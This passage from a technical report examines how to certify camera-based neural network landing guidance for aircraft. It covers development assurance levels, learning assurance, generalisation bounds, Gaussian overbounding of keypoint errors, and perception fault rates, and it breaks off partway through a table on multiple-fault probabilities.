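The total is about 50 times the limit, and making the camera ten times better reduces the total by less than 1 per cent. With the original camera, the total would stay within 2×10⁻⁷ only if the common cause occurred in fewer than one in ten million approaches. The developer would reduce the risk more by removing the shared search area than by improving the network.

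In the example, the developer has to demonstrate that the cross-check would miss a dangerous satellite error with a probability of no more than 2×10⁻³, whatever the reason. About 1,500 independent cases without a miss would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, whereas supporting the whole requirement directly would take 15 million approaches. Developers can add artificial satellite errors to recorded approaches instead of waiting for real faults. They would have to rerun the complete software on the original images, so that each error also reaches the search area and the filter. Such tests cover only the kinds of satellite error that the developers thought to add, and they would not reveal a wrong descent angle in the database that both sources use.

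## The case for assuring how the network is developed

The error bounds and cross-checks described so far depend on a figure for how often the network is wrong. For ordinary software, aviation authorities don't ask for such a figure and instead accept evidence that engineers specified what a program must do, designed and coded it accordingly, and checked every step. Some engineers and regulators want equivalent evidence for neural networks.

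### Levels in place of failure rates

A transmitter wears out, and technicians can count how often that happens. A program doesn't wear out. If it contains an error, every copy fails whenever the inputs trigger it. Analysts therefore give software a development assurance level (DAL) that reflects the worst failure it could cause. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to five classes of hazard. For large passenger aircraft, the same classes also determine numerical targets for whole systems:

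| Worst effect of a failure | Target for the whole system, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 |

DO-178C is the industry's guidance for airborne software. Its objectives include tracing code back to requirements and showing that the tests exercise all of it, but none of them is a failure rate. In a fault tree for a landing system, the analyst enters measured failure rates for the hardware but none for the software, provided the developer has met the objectives for the software's level. The analyst then compares the total with the target in the second column.

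In ICAO's Category III example, undetected false guidance always destroys the aircraft, so software that could cause such guidance by itself would need level A. But if a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail together, the industry guideline ARP4754A allows one to be at level A and the other at level C. Level C might therefore be enough for a camera that only cross-checks another source.

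### What replaces traceability

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement from the aircraft down to individual lines of code. The FAA explains that this isn't possible for a learned component, because nobody can trace thousands of network weights to the requirements above them. Test coverage is also much less useful. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so testing it on a single picture of a runway can exercise almost all the code and reveal very little.

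The proposed substitute is learning assurance, which controls the data and training as strictly as DO-178C controls the code. The reason, according to a European Union Aviation Safety Agency paper for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026), is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

The developer starts by defining the operating domain. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. One uses explicit parameters, such as weather, time of day and the aircraft's position, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. The other uses software to search a large collection of unlabelled images for characteristics the developer did not think to list.

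The data then have to represent this domain. Labelling errors should be small and average out to zero, and the images should be independent samples with the same mix of conditions as in service. LARD 2.0 would not meet that last requirement, because its random poses are spread evenly. The developer also needs separate sets of images for training, for comparing candidate networks, and for testing the chosen network. Repeated comparisons gradually fit the choice of network to the comparison images, so only the test images give a fair estimate of performance on new images.

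That estimate is the evidence that the network generalises. The developer has to confirm it again on the aircraft's computer, because converting a network for different hardware can change its output. In flight, monitors check whether the images are still within the operating domain and whether the outputs are plausible.

### The Daedalean studies

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, worked out this process in two joint studies published in 2020 and 2021. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and verification rising on the right. EASA and Daedalean added a second dip for data and training, turning the V into a W. Their examples were Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance and its system for detecting other aircraft.

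Balduzzi and colleagues then carried out an FAA-sponsored practical trial of the process on the landing system. The system uses one forward-looking camera and calculates deviations from the glide path much as an ILS receiver does. The domain was limited to hard-surface runways, in daylight and good visibility, for private and other general aviation aircraft. One goal was to test whether the system could serve as a backup when GPS fails or loses integrity, initially as optional safety equipment.

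The hazard analysis assigned assurance levels to the system's functions. It also included fault trees for loss of guidance and wrong guidance during landing, in both cases without an alert from the system. The safety assessment examined how long errors persist from image to image, which must be known to calculate a per-approach figure.

In March 2021, the team flew eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida, in a Cessna 182 with FAA researchers present. The approaches included normal landings and robustness tests. The camera's fixed aperture and 5-millisecond exposure limit made some images much darker than the scene looked to the people on board. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. According to a press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system recognised runways that were missing from its training data as well as familiar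 ones. This is good evidence that the concept works, but even eighteen faultless approaches would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent.

### How far generalisation bounds reach

Balduzzi and colleagues also use statistical learning theory, which can limit the difference between a network's error on the data used in development and its error on new data. A typical bound has the form

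P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the development data, and E_out is the expected error on new data from the same domain. ε is the permitted gap between them, which shrinks with more data, and δ is the probability that the data were unrepresentative enough to break the bound.

To apply this to integrity, count an approach as 1 if it produces hazardously misleading information and as 0 otherwise. E_out is then the integrity risk. For a finished network and n independent test approaches, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

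ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a million approaches and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.0012, so even if none of the approaches failed, the bound would guarantee only that the risk is below 0.0012. That is 6,000 times the CAT I limit of 2×10⁻⁷. Reducing ε to that limit would take 3.7×10¹³ approaches, or more than 900,000 years of commercial flights at the current rate of about forty million a year.

A tighter formula for tests with no failures reduces this to the 15 million approaches calculated earlier, but no further. A bound that uses the training images is even weaker, because it has to cover every network that the training could have produced. For a million weights of 8 bits each, a million training approaches give an ε of about 1.7, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

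Generalisation bounds are more useful for average errors, such as the mean error in pixels. They can support a claim that the network will be about as accurate in service as it was in testing, if conditions stay the same. But the earlier comparison of two detectors with equal means showed that an average is almost no guide to rare large errors.

### Looking inside a landing network

EASA's guidance also calls for monitoring a network's internal representation of the scene. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to produce evidence about this representation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network, trained on LARD 2.0, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The final stage, which turns these descriptions into four runway corners, has only about 1,500 parameters, so nearly everything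 the network has learned about runways must be in the descriptions.

The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers searched for 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, such that a combination of at most eight approximates any patch. The images come from four sources with different visual styles. If an atom is active about equally often in all four, the researchers classify it as content, such as threshold markings or runway edges. If it is active mainly in one or two, they classify it as style, because it probably responds to something like a rendering artefact. They put the dividing line at the median, so half the atoms count as content by definition.

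Content atoms accounted for 82 per cent of the total weight in the corner predictions. Valentin and colleagues argue that a network must at least separate content from style, and rely mainly on content, before anyone can assure it. They do not claim an error rate.

Their own comparison reveals a weakness in the measure. A second network, trained without the usual pretraining on general images, scored 80 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first network's score. Yet its median corner error on the test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The score also depends on how often an atom is active, and atoms confined to one source are probably active less often overall. Some of the preference for content may therefore come from how the researchers calculate the score. They also point out that if all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to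 clear sky will count as content.

They used the same atoms to build a monitor that rejects an image when it contains too few familiar features. With only 34 atoms, the monitor ranked an image containing the runway above one with all four runway corners out of view 96 per cent of the time. This is promising for such a simple monitor, but they did not specifically test the more dangerous case of a taxiway that resembles the runway.

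### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation, had not yet appeared.

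EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. Their 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target date. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for the end of December and supporting documents for mid-2027. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service, up to level C. It could therefore apply to a camera that cross-checks a level A source, but not to one that guides a Category III landing alone.

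The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that do not change once in service, because the regulations only require a system to perform its function without unacceptable hazards. But it considers the existing software and hardware guidance inadequate for these networks. It wants to gain experience with low-risk applications first, and it agrees on methods for each project in documents called issue papers.

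The FAA also sponsors research into higher levels. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE engineers (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), develops a safety argument for a hypothetical three-camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The argument has to show that the specification describes what the system needs to do, that the system meets the specification, and that anything else in the system is harmless. Paul and colleagues assumed level A to make the exercise demanding. They acknowledge that the method needs more work, and their report is not FAA policy.

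### The missing number

Critics object that even complete development records give the analyst nothing to enter in the fault tree. The FAA adds that conventional failure analysis may not work either, because engineers may be unable to identify every way a network can behave abnormally.

Supporters of development assurance reply that conventional software isn't given a failure probability in the fault tree either. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network the same way, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Only the hardware that runs it has random failures.

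The reply is convincing for the code that runs the network, but less convincing for the network's perception errors. A satellite receiver's software has an assurance level, but its range measurements still need an error bound and a prior fault probability. A neural network is both software and a source of measurements, so it needs both kinds of evidence.

SAE International and EUROCAE's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Someone therefore has to decide how often the network may be wrong and show that it stays within that limit. Learning assurance determines whether a measured error rate can be trusted, though it can't supply the rate itself. For example, if test images had leaked into the training set, the measured error rate would be too low, and the development records might be the only evidence of the leak.

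## Whether a simple distribution can safely bound neural perception errors

The multipliers in protection level formulas, such as 5.33, are safe only if a Gaussian overbounds the real errors, meaning that its tails are at least as heavy as theirs. Overbounding the errors of each measurement guarantees a safe bound on the position error only under certain conditions, and the errors of a network that locates runway corners probably violate most of them.

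### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose a network's error in each image coordinate is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of one pixel in 99.9 per cent of cases and ten pixels in the remaining 0.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but real measurement errors often have this shape, with a narrow core and rare large errors.

The standard deviation of all the errors together is 1.05 pixels, and a Gaussian of that width fits nearly all of the data well. Multiplying the standard deviation by 5.33 gives a limit of 5.6 pixels, which a Gaussian error would exceed once in ten million cases. The actual rate is about 6 in 10,000, because 0.1 per cent of the errors come from the wide Gaussian and more than half of those are larger than 5.6 pixels. The errors from the wide Gaussian account for almost all of the integrity risk but are too rare to affect the fit much.

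The error in this example exceeds 38.9 pixels with a probability of 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian with the same probability of exceeding 38.9 pixels has a standard deviation of 38.9/5.33, or 7.3 pixels. This Gaussian overstates almost every error and describes the network poorly, but it is safe down to a probability of 10⁻⁷. Bounding all errors, however rare, would require a standard deviation of ten pixels.

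### What an overbound has to satisfy

Bruce DeCleene gave the usual definition in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is no greater than x, and let F_O(x) be the same probability for the overbound. Then

F_O(x) ≥ F(x) for x ≤ 0  and  F_O(x) ≤ F(x) for x ≥ 0

At any distance from zero, the overbound must leave at least as much probability farther out, on both sides.

The bound needs to be checked across the whole error distribution, at least as far out as the required probability, and not only at 5.33 standard deviations from zero. *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, by Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, gives an example with seven GPS satellites above Toulouse. Every range error is within 5.33 standard deviations, but the errors combine so unfavourably that the height error exceeds the protection level. A limit on each error does not determine how often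 several moderately large errors occur together, which depends on the rest of the distribution.

DeCleene proved that bounds on single measurements carry over to the position if the measurement errors are independent and if all the distributions, real and bounding, are symmetric about zero with a single peak. The position error is a weighted sum of measurement errors, so the proof replaces them with their overbounds one at a time. If O replaces Y in the sum X + Y, the probability of a result below some negative value z changes by

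∫₀^∞ [f_X(z + y) − f_X(z − y)] × [F_Y(y) − F_O(y)] dy

where f_X is the probability density of X. The second bracket is never negative, because O bounds Y. Nor is the first, because z + y is at least as close to zero as z − y, and a symmetric density with one peak is higher there. The replacement can therefore only make large negative errors more likely, and by symmetry the same holds for positive ones. Independence allows the proof to multiply the two brackets. Without a single peak, the first bracket could be negative, and the overbound could understate the risk.

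A sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian, so the usual protection level formula remains correct with the larger standard deviations.

### The cost in metres

The pixel example meets all of DeCleene's conditions if the errors in different coordinates are independent. Four corners have eight coordinates, and Trilles and colleagues extend the bound farther out when several errors combine, to the required probability divided by their number. This raises the standard deviation from 7.3 to 7.7 pixels. With the camera from the earlier sections, the bound on height error from noise alone becomes:

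| | One-pixel Gaussian errors | With rare ten-pixel errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km, full pose | 7 m | 57 m |
| 2 km, attitude known | 3 m | 25 m |
| Decision height, full pose | 1.5 m | 12 m |
| Decision height, attitude known | 1 m | 8 m |

At 2 km, one error in a thousand is therefore enough to raise the bound above even the 35 m alert limit when the system has to estimate its own attitude. The fault term of the protection level grows by the same factor.

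Much of this growth comes from using a Gaussian. If the eight coordinates had equal weight in the height estimate and the developer knew the exact error distribution, the protection level would only have to triple. Two coordinates rarely have wide errors in the same image, but an overbound of 7.7 pixels treats all eight as having wide errors in every image.

### Dropping symmetry and the single peak

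Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2006), in *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions*, removed the conditions on shape by using two bounds. For every x, the real distribution must satisfy

F_R(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_L(x)

The left bound L is usually a Gaussian with mean −μ, and the right bound R is its mirror image with mean +μ. The errors still have to be independent, but they may be biased, lopsided or have several peaks. The protection level becomes

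PL = Σ |sᵢ| μᵢ + K × √(Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²)

where sᵢ is again the weight of measurement i in the position and K is the Gaussian multiplier. The biases add up in full because they might all push the position the same way.

This method's weakness is that the left bound must have a heavier tail than the data on the left and a lighter one on the right. A Gaussian can often meet both conditions only if μ is very large. Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004) eased this requirement by letting the total probability of each bound exceed one, since only one tail of each bound is used to calculate the protection level.

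In *Gaussian Bounds of Sample Distributions for Integrity Analysis*, Blanch, Walter and Enge bound a sample distribution in two steps. They first find a pair of symmetric, single-peaked bounds, which need not be Gaussian, and then overbound each with a Gaussian. The biases are usually much smaller than with paired Gaussians. However, the first step requires a complicated optimisation, and anyone given only the final μ and σ cannot easily check them.

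A simpler approach is to keep DeCleene's inequality and compensate for the missing conditions with a larger multiplier. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, calculated how much larger it has to be in the worst case. At a risk of about 10⁻⁷, the factor is no more than 1.14 for up to ten independent errors and 1.60 for 60. Protection levels would need to be up to 14 per cent higher for four runway corners and up to 60 per cent higher for 30 keypoints. For four corners, allowing for asymmetry and extra peaks adds little compared with the sevenfold growth caused by the heavy tail.

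Engineers can also bound only the core of the distribution and treat every error outside it as infinitely large. Trilles and colleagues show that the share of errors outside the core must then be less than the integrity risk divided by the number of errors. For eight coordinates and a risk of 10⁻⁷, the limit is 1.25×10⁻⁸. Putting the ten-pixel errors outside the core would make that share 80,000 times the limit.

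### A tighter shape for heavy tails

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, use a Cauchy distribution near zero and a Gaussian farther out, with a transition that preserves the single peak. The Cauchy distribution's sharp peak lets it follow the core of heavy-tailed data closely, but its very heavy tails greatly exaggerate the largest errors.

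They first simulated satellite positioning over 24 hours, with errors much like those in the pixel example but with 10 per cent drawn from the wide Gaussian instead of 0.1 per cent. For a risk of 10⁻⁹, the vertical protection level was on average 15 per cent lower than with a single Gaussian bound. They then used 4,562 real errors, recorded in one hour in Hong Kong from satellites low in the sky. With these errors, the protection level was 48 per cent lower than with the two-step Gaussian method and 21 per cent lower than with an older non-Gaussian bound. In further simulations with slightly biased errors, the advantage over the two-step method grew from 7 to 24 per cent as the share of wide errors fell from 40 to 5 per cent, which is encouraging for a camera whose large errors are rare.

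The bound needs more parameters than a Gaussian. This is a problem for satellite systems, which have to broadcast the parameters, but hardly one for a camera system that can store them on board. The receiver also has to combine the distributions numerically instead of adding variances. Li and colleagues assume independent errors throughout.

The tails are a bigger concern. In the first simulation, the wide errors have a standard deviation of 10 m, but the bound's tails have a standard deviation of only 8.72 m. The real distribution is therefore heavier than the bound beyond about 37 m, a distance the simulated errors exceed about twice in 100,000 cases. The Hong Kong sample of 4,562 errors is too small to establish what happens once in a billion cases. The method describes the observed errors more tightly than the older methods do, but like them it relies on a Gaussian tail beyond those errors.

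### Keypoint errors against the conditions

Keypoint errors vary with distance, lighting, and the runway's paint and surroundings. Even if the errors were Gaussian in each condition, combining errors from different conditions would produce heavy tails, as in the pixel example.

The errors may not be centred on zero either. In an example from the DLR survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, artificially brightening an image moved the corners detected at the top of a tree along with the edge of the overexposed area, so the errors had a preferred direction. If the developer can guarantee only that the bias in each coordinate is below one pixel, the bias term adds between 1.4 and 4 m to the height bound at 2 km with full pose, depending on how the weight is spread over the coordinates. That is tolerable under the 35 m limit but takes up a large share of the 10 m limit.

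A second peak appears in the error distribution if the network sometimes places a runway corner at the end of a painted marking instead of the end of the runway. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* describes the same difficulty with satellite data, where engineers often can't tell whether small humps far from zero are due to chance or real behaviour.

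*Feature Error Model for Integrity of Pattern-based Visual Positioning* (Zhu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) models the location error of a corner as a function of the brightness around it. According to the DLR survey, the model performed well and gives a conservative noise estimate, but it applies to chessboard-like corners, where two dark and two light squares meet. In 2022 the survey found no suitable models for other kinds of feature. A runway corner has a different shape, and a neural network uses much more of the image than the few pixels around the corner. The calibration results described earlier provide little evidence about the tails of the error distribution for runway corners located by a neural network.

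### One image, one network

Independence is the one condition that none of these methods relaxes. For two errors e₁ and e₂ with correlation ρ, the variance of the weighted sum is

s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + 2ρ s₁s₂σ₁σ₂

The usual formula leaves out the last term. If the two weights have the same sign and the correlation is positive, the true variance is larger than the calculated one.

At 2 km with known attitude, independent errors of one pixel give the sideways position a standard deviation of 0.18 m and a bound of 0.95 m at a probability of 10⁻⁷. If the horizontal errors of the four corners have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because of motion blur, the standard deviation rises to 0.26 m. The error then exceeds 0.95 m about 3 times in 10,000, roughly 3,000 times as often as the bound allows.

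The same correlation reduces the error in the runway's apparent width by about 30 per cent, because shifting both edges together leaves the width unchanged. A developer therefore can't assume that the highest plausible correlation is the worst case in every direction.

Correlation also limits the benefit of extra keypoints. If 30 keypoint errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of one pixel, their average has a standard deviation of 0.18 pixels. With a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair, this rises to 0.36 pixels, and adding more keypoints cannot bring it below 0.32. The theoretical improvement from four to 30 keypoints described earlier assumes the correlation is zero, or that the developer knows it exactly and can remove it.

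Errors can be uncorrelated without being independent. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that uncorrelated errors are independent if they are Gaussian, a property that the threshold of the usual residual test relies on. Suppose haze causes the ten-pixel errors and affects all eight coordinates in the same images, but each error still has its own random direction. Every correlation is then zero, but with equal weights, the true 10⁻⁷ limit on the height error is 39 times the one-pixel standard deviation, compared with 16 times if the wide errors occur separately. The 7.7-pixel Gaussian gives a limit of 41 times, which still covers this case, but DeCleene's proof no longer guarantees that it will.

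Satellite errors aren't fully independent either. Inside GNSS calls the assumption of independence "virtually never true", because neighbouring signals cross the same atmosphere and reflect off the same buildings. Trilles and colleagues describe a method for bounding correlated Gaussian errors in Kalman filters, but list its extension to non-Gaussian errors as an open problem. Camera errors are more strongly correlated, because one exposure and one set of network weights produce all the corners, while satellite signals come from separate transmitters in different parts of the sky.

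### Three ways to rescue the bound

Optimists can reply that satellite navigation has worked for decades without strictly meeting the conditions, because engineers add margin. The simplest way to add margin is to use a larger standard deviation, but it is hard to know how large it should be. A developer who collected 10,000 independent errors from the pixel example would see about ten from the wide Gaussian, and the largest would typically be around 16 pixels. A Gaussian that bounds these data has a standard deviation of 4.2 pixels, and errors would exceed a 10⁻⁷ limit calculated from it about 240 times too often. Observing the 10⁻⁷ point directly would take tens of millions of independent errors, and Trilles and colleagues call collecting data on this scale "generally unrealistic".

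Developers can also bound each operating condition separately, much as satellite engineers already sort their data by the satellite's height above the horizon. If all the ten-pixel errors occur in haze and a monitor detects haze, the system can use the one-pixel bound in clear air and stop the approach in haze. The height bound at 2 km then falls from 57 m back to 7 m, but one approach in a thousand is lost. When the monitor misses haze, the height error exceeds the clear-air bound 59 per cent of the time. To keep this contribution to the risk below 10⁻⁷, the monitor may miss no more than one hazy case in 6,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 independent hazy cases without a miss. A flight-test programme that large is possible, but the developer would have to repeat it for every condition that widens the errors, and it would not cover conditions that nobody has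 thought to monitor.

The third reply, to treat the tail as a fault, seems the most promising because it requires the least knowledge of rare errors. ARAIM already does this. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes ARAIM's fault-free error models as valid 99.999 per cent of the time, and the fault monitor handles the rest. With this approach, the developer needs to know how often large errors occur, but not how large they are. If about 30,000 independent observations of a corner contained no large error, they would support, with 95 per cent confidence, a large-error rate below 10⁻⁴.

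In the pixel example, however, each corner has a wide error in one of its two coordinates about twice in a thousand images. That is eleven times the highest fault rate at which four corners can meet the CAT I budget when attitude is unknown. When attitude is known, the monitor can allow for two faulty corners at once, and three or more would be faulty in only about 3 images out of 100 million. This calculation again assumes that the corners fail separately. If haze affects all four in one image out of a thousand, the monitor has no healthy corners to compare them with, and the developer has to show that such images are rare enough or that another monitor rejects them.

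## Which perception faults to assume and how often they occur

A developer who treats large errors as faults does not have to describe the tail of the error distribution, but must give the monitor a list of possible faults and the probability of each. Satellite engineers call this list a threat model. The safety case covers only the faults on the list, so the developer must argue that all others are rare enough to ignore.

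### The satellite threat model

Each assumed fault needs a size, a rate and a duration. The usual example is the GPS major service failure, whose definition the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines reproduces from Annex 10. This failure occurs when a satellite's range error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy figure it broadcasts and no alert reaches the receiver's antenna within 10 seconds. For a satellite that broadcasts 2.4 m, the range error limit is 10.6 m. The probability of a major service failure must not exceed 1×10⁻⁵ per hour.

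A Gaussian error exceeds 4.42 standard deviations about once in 100,000 cases, which matches the usual prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵ for a satellite. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* recommends defining a fault by a fixed boundary like this because any two observers can then agree on whether one occurred. If a fault were defined as any error that did not come from the Gaussian, observers often couldn't tell whether an error was a fault.

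The paper gives separate probabilities to faults of single satellites and to common-cause faults, which affect several satellites at once. It estimates each rate as (k + ½)/T, where k is the number of faults observed in time T. GPS had five single-satellite faults in 11 years, a lower rate than the roughly three a year in the FAA's 2010 figures. With 30 satellites, the estimated rate is 1.9×10⁻⁶ per satellite-hour. The researchers prefer to use the worst three-year window, which gives 5.7×10⁻⁶, but they still recommend 10⁻⁵ because the operator does not commit to a lower rate.

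The method did not work for the Russian constellation GLONASS. GLONASS averaged about 37 single-satellite faults a year, but the count jumped from two in 2015 to 31 in 2016, and some satellites were much more likely to fail again soon after a first fault. The formula assumes a constant rate and independent faults, so the researchers declined to confirm the rate in the draft GLONASS specification. A network that confuses a taxiway with the runway at one airport would probably also fail repeatedly.

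Monitoring has to continue for as long as receivers use the fault rates. The FAA publishes reports with GPS data since 2008 and Galileo data since 2020. In *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso found two Galileo satellite faults between August 2017 and July 2022, one lasting 30 minutes and the other 10.

### A list for the approach camera

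The following list applies the same scheme to a camera that locates runway corners. The durations are estimates based on the cause of each fault.

| Fault | Keypoints it moves | Duration | Monitor that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway, or a taxiway | All, together | Up to the whole approach | Rough position from another sensor; residual test if the proportions differ |
| Corner on the wrong marking | One, or both at one end | Seconds to the whole approach | Residual test, which is much weaker for two corners |
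| Displaced threshold or changed paint | Both at one end | Weeks or months, on every approach to that runway | Satellite position; current airport notices |
| Wrong landmark association | None in the image, but the software swaps their ground coordinates | One image to the whole approach | Residual test, unless landmarks look alike; tracking over several images |
| Water or dirt on the lens | Those behind the spot | Seconds for a droplet, several flights for dirt | Sharpness test; second camera |
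| Miscalibration | All, in a smooth pattern | Until the next maintenance | Satellite position; check against surveyed points |
| Database error | None in the image, but one or more ground coordinates are wrong | Until a correct update, in every aircraft | Satellite position; new survey |
| Unfamiliar scene | Any number, in any direction | Minutes for low sun, weeks for snow | Check that the image is within the operating domain |
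| Deliberate interference | Those the attacker chooses | As long as the attacker continues | Brightness test for a laser; another sensor for a fake runway |

The residual test misses some faults, such as changed paint. Suppose new markings put the visible near end of the runway 150 m beyond the threshold in the database. With the camera from the earlier examples, a full-pose solver at 2 km would place the aircraft about 145 m too far away and 3 m too low. The fault would add a residual of only 1.5, well below the alarm threshold of 4.8. The aircraft would appear to be about 10 m below the path, so the autopilot would climb.

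*Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) points out that a long painted line determines the camera's position across the line but not along it, whereas a painted number determines both. Software that matches images to a map should treat the two differently. It should also detect when every possible match is bad, since the best of them still produces a position. A network that always outputs four corners needs a similar check.

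*Quantifying Feature Association Error in Camera-based Positioning*, by Zhu, Joerger and Meurer of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Virginia Tech, calculates the probability of wrong associations. The researchers simulated a camera approaching three identical chessboards, which the software can match to the map in six ways. The software uses the previous position to predict what the camera should see now, then chooses the match that fits best. The probability of a wrong match was below 10⁻⁷ from the tenth image onwards with four points per board, and from the fifth with 35.

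These limits are calculated for Gaussian noise of one pixel, so they cannot replace a rate measured in flight. They also assume that the previous match was correct. If the software first matches the wrong one of two parallel runways, its prediction for the next image will also be wrong, and the wrong match will continue to fit the prediction.

Several other rows need different kinds of evidence. Thys and colleagues allow one camera failure in ten approaches, partly to account for lens contamination, but this is a limit for the manufacturer, not a measured rate. For database errors, the checksum in the published approach data detects changes made after publication, but not errors in the original survey. Past frequency is a poor guide to deliberate interference, because an attacker can choose the runway, weather and moment at which the system is weakest.

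### Where 10⁻⁴ comes from

Three papers assume a vision fault probability of about 10⁻⁴, but for three different events:

| Source | Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer Bruvik and colleagues | One keypoint is faulty in an image | 10⁻⁴ | Assumption |
| Tian and colleagues | A visual measurement is faulty at a given moment | 10⁻⁴ | Assumption based on hardware quality |
| Thys and colleagues | A vision fault occurs during an approach | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | Earlier figure of 10⁻⁴, raised slightly |

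Thys and colleagues took the earlier figure from *An Effective Integrity Monitoring Scheme for GNSS/INS/Vision Integration* by Jiang, Li and colleagues, which uses the self-driving car as its example of a safety-critical application. The later *IM-GIV* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with that paper, gives a reason for the same value. It assumes 10⁻⁵ for a satellite, 10⁻³ for an inertial unit and 10⁻⁴ for a visual measurement, based on the "hardware qualities" of the equipment. It cites one paper on camera navigation in cities and another on inertial faults in drones.

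Hardware quality helps predict how often a camera breaks, but is little help in predicting how often a network mistakes a marking for a runway corner. Tian and colleagues also tested their error bounds by shifting all the visual measurements by five pixels for 20 seconds. The bound contained the position error, which is evidence of what happens after such a fault, but not of how often one occurs. The same limitation applies to the 184 m corner shift that Valentin and colleagues applied to all their validation images.

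The figure may still be about right, as the first satellite fault rate used in RAIM was. To find out, developers first need a definition of a fault that they can apply to a single image. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues define a fault as a structural error that departs from the Gaussian noise model, such as a misidentified corner. This definition clearly covers a corner placed on the wrong object, but it is unclear whether it covers one that is four pixels off.

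Under the satellite rule, a coordinate would count as faulty if its error exceeded 3.89 standard deviations, which happens with a probability of 10⁻⁴ for a Gaussian error. But the network predicts the standard deviation, and if it predicts larger values, fewer errors count as faults while the protection level rises. A fault rate is therefore meaningful only together with the standard deviations that the network predicted when the developer counted the faults.

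The rate also depends on the software around the network. Thys and colleagues note that plausibility tests in the image processing can remove some faults before they reach the navigation filter. After any change to the network or these tests, the developer would have to show that the old count still applies.

### Per image or per approach

Even with an agreed definition, 10⁻⁴ per keypoint is incomplete without a duration, because the same probability can come from many short faults or a few long ones. With four corners, these faults can affect very different numbers of approaches:

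| Mean duration of a fault | Approaches with at least one faulty corner |
|---|---|
| One image (0.1 s) | 45 in 100 |
| 1 s | 6 in 100 |
| 6 s | 1 in 100 |
| Whole approach (150 s) | 4 in 10,000 |

The faults in the first row would cause a serious continuity problem if each detected fault ended the approach, but a filter could suppress most errors that short. In the last row, faults are rare, but each one lasts long enough to mislead the aircraft. Thys and colleagues assume this last case, treating a vision fault as lasting for the whole approach. They use this assumption to convert a probability per observation into a probability per approach. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues evaluate single images and do not specify a duration.

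For integrity, the per-approach figure is more useful because it matches the requirement, and it is practical to check. Under the satellite formula, with one fault added as a precaution, about 9,400 fault-free approaches would support a rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴. Those approaches would need an independent position reference, because unnoticed faults make the estimated rate too low. They would also have to represent the runways and conditions in service, because one confusing taxiway at an airport outside the sample could cause most of the real faults.

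### What the assumption does to the budget

According to GPS World, most RAIM algorithms assume at most one satellite fault at a time. A camera monitor that does the same for keypoints must set aside part of its integrity budget for double faults. If each of n keypoints is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of two or more faults is approximately

n(n − 1)/2 × p²

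This table compares four runway corners with 20 keypoints. The CAT I budget is 2×10⁻⁷:

| Fault probability per keypoint | Two or more faults, 4 keypoints | Two or more faults, 20 keypoints | Three or more faults, 20 keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 6×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9×10⁻⁸ | 1×10⁻¹² |
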